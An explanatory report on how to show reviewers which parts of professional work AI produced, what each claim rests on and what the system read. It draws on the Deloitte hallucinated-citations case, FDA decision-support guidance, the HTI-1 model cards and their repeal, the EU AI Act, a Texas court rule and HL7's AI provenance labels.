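# What reviewers need to see when checking AI-assisted professional work: labels, sources, data access and reasoning

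## The reviewer's task and the information that can be shown

Many professionals now sign off on work that an artificial intelligence (AI) system drafted in whole or in part, such as clinical notes, legal memos and code changes. A reviewer, the person who answers for accepting the work, should check it before anyone relies on it. A good check takes skill and time, but it also depends on what the reviewer can see. The screen may show only the finished text, or it may also mark the passages that AI wrote, link each statement to a source, list the files that the system opened, or print the system's own account of its reasoning. The designer of the review has to choose which of these to show, and the choice affects which mistakes a reviewer can catch.

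### A report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations gave the consulting firm Deloitte a contract worth about A$440,000 to review the computer system behind automated penalties for people on welfare. Deloitte's 237-page final report, dated 4 July 2025, contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment and references to academic works that do not exist, as the Associated Press (2025) reported that October.

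On 1 July, before the report was published, an official at the department checked the draft's footnotes and sent Deloitte a list of twelve faults, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released under freedom of information law. Nine concerned broken links and three concerned page numbers. Footnote 47 was listed for a stray space in a web address. Footnote 48, in the report as published, cites a book by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford that she never wrote. It would be unfair to blame the official, who had set out to list formatting problems. Nothing on the page showed which footnotes a person had looked up and which a machine had filled in.

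Chris Rudge, the reader who did catch it, knew the field as a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University. He told the Associated Press that he had never heard of the Crawford book, so it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". (Hallucination is the usual term for fabrication by generative AI.) Rudge found up to 20 errors and alerted the press.

Deloitte's first explanation did not mention AI. On 22 August the firm wrote to the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list, and it supplied corrections. Six footnotes had cited the nonexistent Crawford book, each with its own page range, and Deloitte replaced all six citations with the same chapter from a different volume. Five days later a journalist raised the court quotation, which was in the body of the report. Deloitte had attributed it to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court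 order, but the order has no paragraphs with those numbers.

Deloitte gave a fuller account on 2 September, in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) received and has since released. Deloitte wrote that, late in the project, staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house platform that runs OpenAI's models, for two publishing tasks, which were shortening a prepared summary of the court case and completing and formatting citations. For the citations, staff entered the full source list and the draft citations, with an instruction to complete them according to a style guide. Staff then reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but missed others. Six weeks later, the firm's chief executive apologised in harsher terms in a second letter, accepting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion" (Deloitte, 2025). The two letters are hard to reconcile,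 and neither makes clear whether the review was weak or whether parts of it never took place.

The disclosure of AI use was late and incomplete. Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that its client knew the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the client department, replied on 8 September that nobody had told the department that AI was the cause. In the same letter, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) published, she asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back. Deloitte repaid it, as CFO Dive reported. The corrected version, which appeared in October, mentioned AI. But by Deloitte's own description of the change, the new passage covered tools that the department had approved for analysing computer code, not the tools that had completed the footnotes.

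Deloitte wrote in the corrected version that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations (quoted in Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Rudge was more concerned about the court quotation, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law. The web page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) now carries a further corrected version, from 3 February 2026.

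### What the reviewer decides, and four questions

A reviewer can accept, correct, reject or investigate each claim in such a document. Accepting footnote 48 takes no time. Correcting it requires knowing the right source, and rejecting it may mean deleting the sentence that depends on it. Investigating it means searching the publisher's catalogue, which might take a few minutes. But the report has 141 footnotes, several of which cite more than one source. The time and effort needed to check a claim is its verification cost, and hardly any reviewer can fully check every line.

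A large part of the reviewer's job is deciding where to look. After the story broke, a footnote-by-footnote check of the final report flagged more than forty entries for review. Some cited works that did not exist, while others omitted a co-author or cited a web page that had since changed. A reviewer with limited time would want to find the nonexistent works first, but there is no obvious way to do that from the text alone.

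In *AI Wrote It. You Signed It. Now What?*, an essay on consulting practice, Chiarelli argues that whoever used the tool and signed off the work is responsible for it, and that "the AI suggested this" is no defence.

A display can help with the decision by answering four questions:

1. What did the AI make?
2. What does each claim rest on?
3. Which data could the system reach, and what did it read?
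4. What reasons does it give?

A provenance label shows whether, where and how AI produced or changed a piece of work. On the Deloitte draft, it would have marked the citations and one case summary, which are a small share of the 237 pages and a good place to spend those few minutes. The label has to be specific. In October 2026, Western Australia's government was seeking a refund from Deloitte for another report, an A$166,000 study on merging three universities. Deloitte had stated in that report that it used generative AI to help gather research, summarise information and proofread. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, the references still included invented ones, and Guardian Australia found that the report gave a total of A$399m for two costs that add up to A$659m. Stanciuc does not attribute the wrong total to AI, and a blanket statement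 about the whole document gives a reviewer no way to find out whether AI produced it.

Footnotes showed what a claim rests on long before AI, but they work only if someone opens the source. A reviewer also needs to know whether the source supports the claim, not just that it exists. Another of Deloitte's faulty citations gave the wrong title for a real article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney. The department received a complaint that Carney's article argues against the kind of system Deloitte had cited it to support. Deloitte called that reading misguided. To judge who is right, a reviewer has to compare the cited passage with the claim and check for citation support, that is, whether the passage backs the claim.

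Data-access scope covers what an AI system could reach for a task and, within that, what it searched, opened and cited. Here the Deloitte letter is revealing. The inputs that the firm lists for the case summary are a prepared summary and an instruction to shorten it. There is no copy of the court's order among them. A reviewer who knew this would have known that the tool had nothing to check a quotation against, and could have gone to the order. (Deloitte did not explain whether the false quotation was already in the prepared summary or arose in the shortening.)

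The last kind of information a reviewer can be shown is the system's reasons for its output. For example, a tool that completes a partial citation might add a note that the draft gave no title and that the tool supplied the most likely one. That note would be very useful to a reviewer, provided it was true. The released correspondence contains no such explanation from either tool.

### When the information arrives

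All four questions concern the point of use, when the reviewer examines the output on screen. Organisations also produce much information about AI systems for use at other times. It may not meet the reviewer's needs, though it is easy to assume that it will.

Some information about AI tools exists for the people who decide whether to buy or adopt them. Before Deloitte's staff used AI to analyse the department's code, the firm wrote a proposal that set out the approach, the risks, the measures against them and details of the tools. The department assessed the proposal and consented. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) explains that model cards, which describe a model's capabilities, limits and intended uses, serve a similar purpose. Even a thorough document of this kind can be useless to someone checking footnote 48, because it describes a tool in general. Deloitte's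 proposal also described a tool that had not been used on the footnotes.

Other information is for people who investigate after something has gone wrong. The standard example is an audit log, a stored step-by-step record of what a system did. Naik and colleagues interviewed 13 people who build systems in which several AI programs work together. One of them wanted logs and traces for such investigations, so that developers and users could follow the messages between programs in order. Chiarelli warns that a log is of little use if it shows only which tool somebody used on which date. It should also record why they used the tool, what it produced, what they made of the result and where a person stepped in.

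An investigator knows there is a fault and may have weeks to find it, while a reviewer has less time and does not know whether there is one. The same facts can still help both. In its letter of 2 September, Deloitte identified the passages that AI had worked on and the material that staff had put in. Two lines saying this beside the draft on 1 July would have been point-of-use information rather than a later explanation. Whether any law or professional rule would have required those lines is a separate question.

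### How the systems produce what the reviewer sees

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text, and it then builds an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of everything before it. It can do this without looking anything up. Given a half-finished citation, a model can supply a plausible title, a real publisher and a sensible page range, because the citations in its training text look like that.

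Many professional tools therefore give the model documents to work from, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The software splits a collection of documents, such as court judgments or patient records, into passages and builds an index of them. When a user asks a question, the software searches the index for the passages closest to it in wording or meaning. It adds the best few to the model's input along with the question, and the model uses both to write an answer, often citing particular passages.

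This lets the reviewer open the cited passage. If Deloitte's staff had used such a tool for the court case, with the order in the collection, a reviewer could have followed the marker and seen that the order has no paragraph 25. The tool can still give a wrong answer. The search can miss the relevant passage, or the collection may not contain it. The model also still works by continuing text, so it can write a sentence that goes beyond the retrieved passage or cite the wrong passage.

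An agent is a language model that can use tools one after another. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for example to search a mailbox or open a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, repeating this process until it writes a final answer. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single instruction sets off many steps across files and applications, and how the user often has to judge the whole process from the end product and scattered records of the run.

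Their examples of automated office work include a routine that fetches news stories, has a model sort them by relevance, posts the relevant ones to a team's chat channel and files the rest in a spreadsheet. Someone who checks only the channel won't see a relevant story that the model wrongly filed in the spreadsheet. The instruction may also be at fault, since an agent can follow it faithfully and still produce the wrong result. Wu and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who found that developers did little live monitoring of coding agents and more often reviewed the work afterwards.

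Many models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. The trace might restate the problem, try one approach, drop it and try another. The model generates each new piece of text from all the text before it, so the trace can change the answer. Some products show the whole trace, some show a summary, and others show neither. A reviewer may instead see a rationale, which is an explanation the model writes for the reader, sometimes after the answer is fixed. Traces, summaries and rationales are all called stated reasoning. The faithfulness of stated reasoning is the extent to which it reports the factors that actually produced the answer.

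Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking or to miss what it leaves out. An official who approves a neatly formatted footnote without opening the source may be showing this bias, as may a lawyer who overlooks a judgment that the tool left out.

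## What the rules require a reviewer to be shown

The US rule that bears most directly on what a reviewer sees is an exemption from medical device regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps to diagnose or treat patients. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which excluded some of this software from the definition of a device. To qualify, a developer must let clinicians check the basis of the software's recommendations for themselves.

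### The FDA's test of independent review

The exemption concerns clinical decision support, for example a program that reads a patient's record and lists possible treatments. The agency explains how it interprets the law in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that it issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance does not bind developers, but the four criteria behind it are statute. In short, the software must:

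1. not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors;
2. work with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a lab result or a clinical guideline;
3. support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement;
4. enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

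The software has to meet all four criteria. For example, a single blood glucose result is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so a program that analyses the stream is still a device. A program that gives one specific answer normally fails criterion 3. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria.

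For criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the purpose of the software, and the professionals and patients it is for;
- the input data it needs, with plain instructions on how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they must have;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, covering the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies;
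- relevant facts about the individual patient, and what is unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

The purpose, the inputs and the account of development can appear in "the software or labeling", so a manual is enough. But the facts about the patient have to appear in the software's output, which makes them the only item on the list sure to reach the clinician at the point of use. The FDA also wants developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available, so that the clinician is not overloaded.

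Two of the FDA's examples differ mainly in what they show the clinician. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies, and the other ranks depression treatments in much the same way. Both use the patient's diagnosis and demographics, and neither is for urgent decisions. The chemotherapy program meets criterion 4 because the clinician gets the full study reports, a brief summary of each study's strength, the basis of the ranking, the studies that best match the patient, and the drugs' warnings. Nothing in the FDA's description suggests that the depression program's ranking is any worse, but it fails the criterion because it does not supply the full reports or identify the best-matching studies or the warnings.

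A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails for other reasons. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and provides a summary of its performance. The clinician cannot tell which information from the patient's record or the radiologist's report the program used, or which variables influenced its suggestion. The developer also omits details about the training and validation data that a clinician would need to judge whether the results apply to other patients. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure passes because it shows how the patient's data match the criteria in a named guideline and reports whether any expected data were missing from the record. Someone reviewing a legal memo or an audit file could also use information about how the facts match the criteria and whether any are missing.

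These examples come with a traceable basis, such as a guideline or a set of studies. It is harder to say what the basis is when a language model writes the recommendation. The FDA mentions AI and machine learning among the methods that a developer might have to describe, but the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects that the guidance does not address. A rationale that the model writes beside its suggestion might look like a basis without being one. Developers were already struggling with criterion 4 under the FDA's 2022 guidance. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the disclosures that the FDA seemed to want then were "virtually impossible to meet", and developers did not know how much they could explain without giving away proprietary information.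 The current guidance still applies to proprietary software.

Software for urgent decisions fails criterion 4 no matter how much information it shows. The FDA reasons that a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias increases when people must act fast. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, and so is a program that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts the same events over a longer, unspecified period from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test.

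The FDA used to consider urgency under criterion 3, but two of its officials explained in a March 2026 webinar that it now belongs under criterion 4 (Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*). Covington notes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions hasn't changed, and that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". The FDA's examples clarify the term somewhat. It treats a prediction of hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, but not an estimate of the risk of death within 90 days of a lung transplant. Even without a definition, criterion 4 is the better place for the urgency test, because whether someone can review a recommendation depends on how much time they have as well as what they can see.

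A developer whose software fails criterion 4 can still sell it as a device under FDA oversight, and the criterion then doesn't require the developer to show clinicians anything. The most urgent tools, whose mistakes clinicians have the least time to catch, are therefore outside the one rule about showing the basis of a recommendation. That may be reasonable, since regulation of the product replaces review by its user. The criterion also concerns what the software is intended to do, so a developer can meet it even if no clinician ever opens a study report, though the FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests.

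### The 31 source attributes

The question of whether clinicians open this sort of information arose in another part of the same government department, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). ONC runs a voluntary certification programme for health-record software. The California Department of Justice (2026) cites a 2022 federal report that nearly all non-federal acute-care hospitals and about three-quarters of office-based doctors used certified products.

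In January 2024 ONC published a rule known as HTI-1. From the start of 2025, it required developers of certified software to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied, such as one that scores a patient's risk of returning to hospital. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule's repeal, the attributes covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, known risks, training data, validation and performance, and maintenance plans. Many people called this set of attributes an AI model card. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

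The rule did not require any of this to appear beside a prediction. According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-technology association, users had to be able to get a plain-language description "via direct display, drill down, or link out", so a link to another page was enough. A nurse looking at a high risk score could have followed the link and learned how well the tool performed in general, but not which of the patient's results had raised the score.

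In December 2025 the office, then known as ASTP/ONC, proposed to remove the duty. It stated in ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a single source attribute. It gave four reasons for the change:

- Developers had reported that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes during care.
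- The benefits had not appeared. In HTI-1 the office had estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis prediction alone.
- Certified developers had to meet requirements that other technology companies selling similar tools did not.
- Developers had described the requirements as a burden on innovation.

The proposal also cited an executive order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. For the reports about clinicians, ASTP/ONC relied on a letter from the EHR Association, a trade group for the companies that had to produce the attributes. Those companies were in a good position to know, but they also had an interest in the answer.

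The lack of public reports suggests that clinicians rarely used model cards at the bedside. If thousands had been opening them every day, a hospital or a researcher would probably have reported it within the year. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence that hospital committees rarely used them. A committee of ten can make proper use of a model card by reading it once, before the hospital switches a tool on, and this would leave no public trace.

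Vendors and hospitals could check their own access logs, but ASTP/ONC cites no attempt to collect them. Elsewhere in the same document, it does cite usage figures for a function that merges outside records into a patient's chart. Customers of Epic, a large vendor, had used that function to reconcile 66 million medications. Those figures came from vendors' test results for 2024, the year before the source attributes had to be available. At the time of the proposal, the attributes had been available for less than a year.

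Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some said the model card's real readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, who could read it before a tool went live and later compare the vendor's promises with the tool's performance. Most opponents did not defend the card as something for use at the bedside. ASTP/ONC had included administrators in its statement, but it had no more evidence about them than about doctors.

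California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, tried to address the statement directly. His office had been questioning hospitals about their algorithms since August 2022. In February 2026, the California Department of Justice wrote that hospitals relied on vendors' own assurances that tools were unbiased and generally did not know how vendors had modelled the data. It also cited a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and health-system group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The coalition had introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems.

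All this is good evidence that people want the information but poor evidence that they use it. Somebody can rate transparency as important and never open the page, and a hospital's complaint that it lacks information does not show that the 31 attributes supplied it. Bonta's letter is more persuasive in arguing that the regulator should revise the cards if clinicians find them hard to use. He also said that model cards helped health providers comply with federal nondiscrimination law, which requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use factors such as race, sex or age.

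ONC released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. It cuts 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises another seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The proposal would have cut 34, but the final rule still removes the model cards. HHS, ONC's parent department, estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, with a few amendments following on 1 January 2027, according to GAO, Congress's audit office, in *Department of Health and Human Services*. As of early December, the duty to provide source attributes therefore remains in force for about three more weeks.

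According to Nonalgorithmic, the regulator's final position is that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, and that the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. The post objects that many decision-support tools fall outside FDA device review, so only the nondiscrimination rule covers them. This slightly overstates the gap, because a tool that the Cures Act exempts from device review must still meet criterion 4, and the FDA's recommendations for meeting it overlap with the source attributes on intended use, training data and validation. However, those recommendations do not bind developers, and hospitals lose a fixed list that they could hold every certified vendor to. The post advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update.

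The repeal changes less for the reviewer than either side's arguments might suggest, because a model card describes the tool only in general. One attribute could still matter a great deal, for instance if the developer never validated the tool on children and the patient is nine. To reach the clinician, that fact should be displayed when the child's record is open, which HTI-1 never required.

It also did not produce a public count of how often anyone used the information or changed a decision because of it. Such counts are possible. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the figure rose to 84% after human clinical review, so reviewers reversed more than half of the cases the AI did not approve. A hospital that kept a similar record for its own tools would learn how often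 its reviewers overrule them, which model cards do not report.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is broader than the American health rules, and it distinguishes the organisation that uses an AI system from the person who oversees it. Articles 13 and 14 apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits, as well as systems that are part of products already covered by EU safety law.

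Article 13 is about the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The provider of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may create risks, the input data it needs and the measures for human oversight. Where applicable, the instructions also cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Much of this information resembles the source attributes, and most of it would reach an organisation before anybody reviews a particular output.

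Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. But Article 14 does not specify what the screen should show. A provider could try to comply with a warning about over-reliance or with a display that links each finding to the data behind it, which are very different aids to a reviewer. The FDA responds more firmly to the same bias by refusing the exemption when the clinician has no time to check.

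Neither article applies yet. The main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, much professional drafting will fall outside these duties. The list of high-risk uses includes systems that help a judge research and interpret the law, but not tools that help a law firm write a memo or that format a consultant's footnotes.

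Article 50 covers more ordinary uses of AI and has applied since 2 August 2026. Among other things, it requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated or altered text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty therefore doesn't cover a private legal memo or a clinical note, though it might well cover a published government report.

An important exception is that the publisher does not have to make this disclosure if the text has gone through "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. One argument for this exception is that many published texts will soon have had some help from AI, so labelling them all would tell readers very little. Readers can also hold the editor responsible for the text, as with a newspaper article. The exception also gives publishers a reason to review what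 AI writes.

A review can exempt a publisher from the public label, even though readers cannot see how good the review was and Article 50 sets no minimum for it. Deloitte says its staff went over the AI-completed citations in the Australian report, but they missed the invented ones. Someone who published such a report in the EU today could plausibly rely on the exception, leaving readers with only the internal review to protect them. Article 50 does not require the publisher to tell its own reviewer which passages AI wrote or what they are based on.

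The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI content in June 2026, to help companies comply with Article 50. Under the first draft, from December 2025, publishers that relied on the exception were to record who held editorial responsibility, when that person approved the text and which version they approved. This record helps an inspector check later whether a review took place. An organisation that wants the review to find mistakes will have to mark the AI passages itself and keep the marks in the working draft until somebody signs it off, even if it removes them before publication.

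### A court rule on AI-assisted briefs

Courts are concerned about AI use because lawyers have filed briefs that cite cases invented by AI. Under Local Civil Rule 7.2(f) of the federal trial court for the Northern District of Texas, a party that used generative AI to prepare a brief must disclose this on the first page, under the heading "Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence". If the judge so directs, the party must also identify the parts it prepared with AI.

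The first-page notice is a blanket statement, like the one in Deloitte's report for Western Australia. The power to ask for the specific parts is more useful, but only if the judge already has some reason to ask. The broad definition of generative AI covers any tool that can generate new content in response to a prompt, which could include features that many lawyers now use without much thought. If nearly every brief carries the notice, judges may stop paying attention to it.

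The reviewer who answers for the brief is the lawyer who signs it, not the judge, and the rule affects that lawyer indirectly. A party that files a brief without the notice certifies that it did not use generative AI for any part of it. A partner who signs a junior colleague's draft therefore has to find out whether the colleague used AI, or risk a false certification. The rule does not specify how the partner should find out, and the partner may simply ask the colleague, but it gives firms a strong reason to record AI use during drafting. Including the notice does not excuse a bad citation, because under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure a lawyer's signature already certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the legal arguments have a proper basis.

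| Rule | Who must be shown what | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA criterion 4 (Cures Act exemption) | Clinicians: the basis of each recommendation, including relevant patient facts and missing data | Patient facts with the output; background may be in the labelling | In force as a condition of the exemption; the January 2026 guidance is non-binding |
| HTI-1 source attributes | Users of certified health-record software: 31 facts about each predictive tool | On request; a link is enough | In force until HTI-5 removes the duty on 28 December 2026 |
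| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers of high-risk systems: instructions covering purpose, accuracy, risks, inputs and oversight | With the system | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing high-risk systems: what they need to understand, interpret and override the output | During use | Postponed to the same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (public-interest text) | The public: that AI generated or altered the text, unless a human reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility | By the reader's first exposure to the text | In force since 2 August 2026; voluntary code since June 2026 |
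| Northern District of Texas, Local Civil Rule 7.2(f) | The court: that a party used generative AI for a brief, and for which parts if the judge asks | On filing, on the first page | In force |

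## Writing a provenance label

The rules leave most of a label's design to the organisation that uses it. The organisation has to decide what counts as AI involvement, how small a piece of work each label covers, what the label records, and what happens to it when people copy or edit the work. *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide from the health-record standards organisation HL7, tries to answer these questions in detail. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is HL7's standard for dividing a patient's record into small structured units called resources, each of which might hold one lab result or one care plan.

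### What counts as AI involvement

HL7 defines AI very broadly, as any computer-based logic that processes health data in a way that might later affect confidence in the data. This includes a program that summarises clinical notes and one that only picks out medical terms in them. Developers therefore don't have to argue about whether an old rule-based program is really AI. But a hospital that applied the definition strictly could end up labelling a large part of its records, which would not help a reviewer decide where to look.

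Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, credit AI tools but not basic tools such as compilers and text editors, according to *Guidance for AI tools and developers using AI assistance*, a repost of the project's policy. An organisation could similarly exempt spelling and formatting in documents, but it would be a mistake to base the exemption on the name of the task, because Deloitte's work on its footnotes might then have been exempt.

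A better test is whether the tool could have changed a fact, number, source or conclusion. Under this test, a spelling checker that only underlines words needs no label, but a language model that tidies footnotes does.

HL7's guide relies on the system that produces a record to declare its use of AI, and does not cover detecting it. A missing label therefore means little if the record came from a system that does not follow the guide.

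### How fine the label should be

A label can cover a document, a section, a sentence, a data field or a line of code. Finer labels give the reviewer less to search through, but they take more work to create and are harder to keep accurate as people edit.

HL7 requires a label on every resource that AI has influenced, even if AI supplied only one field. The label is the code AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". It does not show how much of the resource AI affected or whether a clinician reviewed it. Developers may also label individual fields. In one of HL7's examples, a diagnostic report has this label on its conclusion and on the matching diagnosis code, for a bloodstream infection with *Staphylococcus aureus*. A reviewer can see that AI supplied the interpretation and had no part in the rest of the report. HL7 points out that another program could drop the AI's conclusion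 and still use everything else.

The meaning of the resource label has changed during drafting. In the HL7 ballot version, it meant that AI had influenced the whole resource, but it now means that AI influenced at least part of it. Software that follows the older text could treat a report as entirely AI-written when AI influenced only one field.

Labels can also show both origin and review status. In *Exploring Industry Practices and Perspectives on AI Attribution in Co-Creative Use Cases*, He and Do interviewed 12 people who work on generative AI products at a large multinational company. One of them, the design lead for a data-management tool, had created a system of coloured dots to mark AI contributions. One colour marks values the software added automatically because its confidence was above a threshold. Another marks values below the threshold, which need human review, and a third marks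 values a user has approved. The dots let a reviewer go straight to the values that need review, though the automatically added ones may also deserve a check, since a confident system can be wrong.

A label usually works best when it covers a single item that the reviewer checks. In a table this is a cell, and in a legal memo it is a sentence or a citation. If AI drafted the whole document, one label for the document is enough.

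### What the label should record

A label that shows only that AI was involved takes little storage and is easy to read. The reviewer may also need details, which HL7 puts in a separate resource called Provenance. Systems don't have to create this resource, but if they create one for AI use, it must follow HL7's format.

| Detail | Why someone would want it | Where HL7 puts it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | To find all the work of a model that turns out to be faulty | An "agent" with the role of author, linked to a description of the AI system |
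| Time | To see whether the AI worked before or after a source changed | The times when the activity occurred and when the system recorded it |
| Instruction | To see whether the request was wrong | An "entity" that holds the prompt |
| Inputs | To open what the AI worked from, and notice what it lacked | Further entities, such as a PDF or an earlier lab result |
| Human changes | To separate the AI's version from the editor's | No dedicated field; a later Provenance resource can cover the edit |
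| Who checked | To know whom to ask | An agent with the role of verifier |

The inputs and the human check matter most when someone is using the output, while the model's version is more useful later. If a hospital learns that a model has been misreading potassium results, it can search for every Provenance resource that names the model and review the results attached to them. The AIAST label alone does not identify the model, so HL7 advises organisations that want this kind of search to require Provenance in their own policies.

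The same search works for a faulty prompt only if the hospital stored the prompt as a shared document. If each Provenance resource contains its own copy, nobody can search for the prompt by reference. Prompts can also contain patient data, so a hospital has to protect them as it does the patient record.

### A lab result from a PDF

In an example from HL7's guide, a clinic receives a lab report as a PDF and a language model turns it into structured data. The fictional patient is Alton Walsh, and the test is HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over about the previous three months. The table below combines the result from the guide's ballot version with the Provenance resource HL7 supplies for it.

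| Part of the record | Field | Stored content |
|---|---|---|
| Lab result | Test code | 41995-2, "Hemoglobin A1c [Mass/volume] in Blood" |
| Lab result | Value | 9.4% |
| Lab result | Date of result | 18 February 2025 |
| Lab result | Status | Final |
| Lab result | Free-text note | Reference range 4.0–6.0% |
| Lab result | Security label | Empty in the example; the current guide requires AIAST |
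| Provenance | Target (the output) | The bundle that holds the patient's details and the result |
| Provenance | Author | An example AI system, a large language model from "Acme Devices" |
| Provenance | Source (the input) | The lab results PDF |
| Provenance | Time | Began 1 October 2023 at 12:00; recorded at 12:05 |
| Provenance | Verifier | None |

In a real record, several details here would deserve a reviewer's attention. The test code is for a mass per volume, but the value is a percentage. The Provenance resource dates the AI's work to October 2023, more than 16 months before the result the AI supposedly read. These are probably slips in sample data and harmless in a guide, but neither the AIAST code nor the Provenance resource would prevent them. The bundle also includes a request to update whichever patient has the identifier in the AI's output. If the AI misread the identifier,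 a correct result could go into the wrong patient's record, so the reviewer should check the patient as well as the number.

A clinician should not have to read any of this in its stored form. The screen might show:

> **HbA1c 9.4%** (range on lab report: 4.0–6.0%)
> 18 February 2025 · **AI-assisted**
>
> *On clicking "AI-assisted":*
> Source: lab results PDF (open)
> System: example language model, Acme Devices
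> Human check: none on record

After checking, the reviewer could change the last line to "Patient, value, unit and date compared with the PDF", followed by their name and the time. This is more useful than a tick because the next reader can see that nobody checked the test code.

A version of this display is under development in Germany. Malte Sussdorff, an engineer at the software firm cognovis, has implemented the guide at two medical practices with about ten doctors in total. In Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026), a write-up of an August online meeting, he describes a web application that will show an "AI assisted" chip beside any field that AI has touched. Clicking the chip will open the full Provenance. A doctor already approves the AI's suggestions before the system saves them. The system stored Provenance but not the AIAST code when the meeting began, and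 Sussdorff opened a ticket during the call to add it. The code makes the chip simpler to build because the software can check one field instead of searching for Provenance every time it displays a value.

The guide is now between a ballot draft and an official standard. HL7's *Package Versions* (2025), a registry page, lists two ballot builds from December 2025. In August 2026 the editors were still working through the ballot responses. Their biggest open question was whether to make the label compulsory, which HL7 has since done. By late November the working copy was titled "1.0.0 - STU 1" (standard for trial use), but it still had a notice that it was not an authorised publication and a placeholder for the plain-language summary. A hospital can build on the guide now, but it should record which version it followed.

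### Labels on code

Software developers already keep a detailed history of their work. Most projects, including the Linux kernel, use Git, which records each saved change as a commit with a message that can end in tags. Kernel contributors add a "Signed-off-by" tag to certify that they have the right to submit the code.

The Linux kernel's written policy on AI, *AI Coding Assistants*, shipped with Linux 7.0. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) explains that an AI agent cannot add a Signed-off-by tag, so a human remains accountable for every change. AI-assisted work must follow the same development process as any other contribution and should carry an "Assisted-by" tag. A further patch, headed *docs*, warns contributors that leaving out this tag "may impede the acceptance" of their work.

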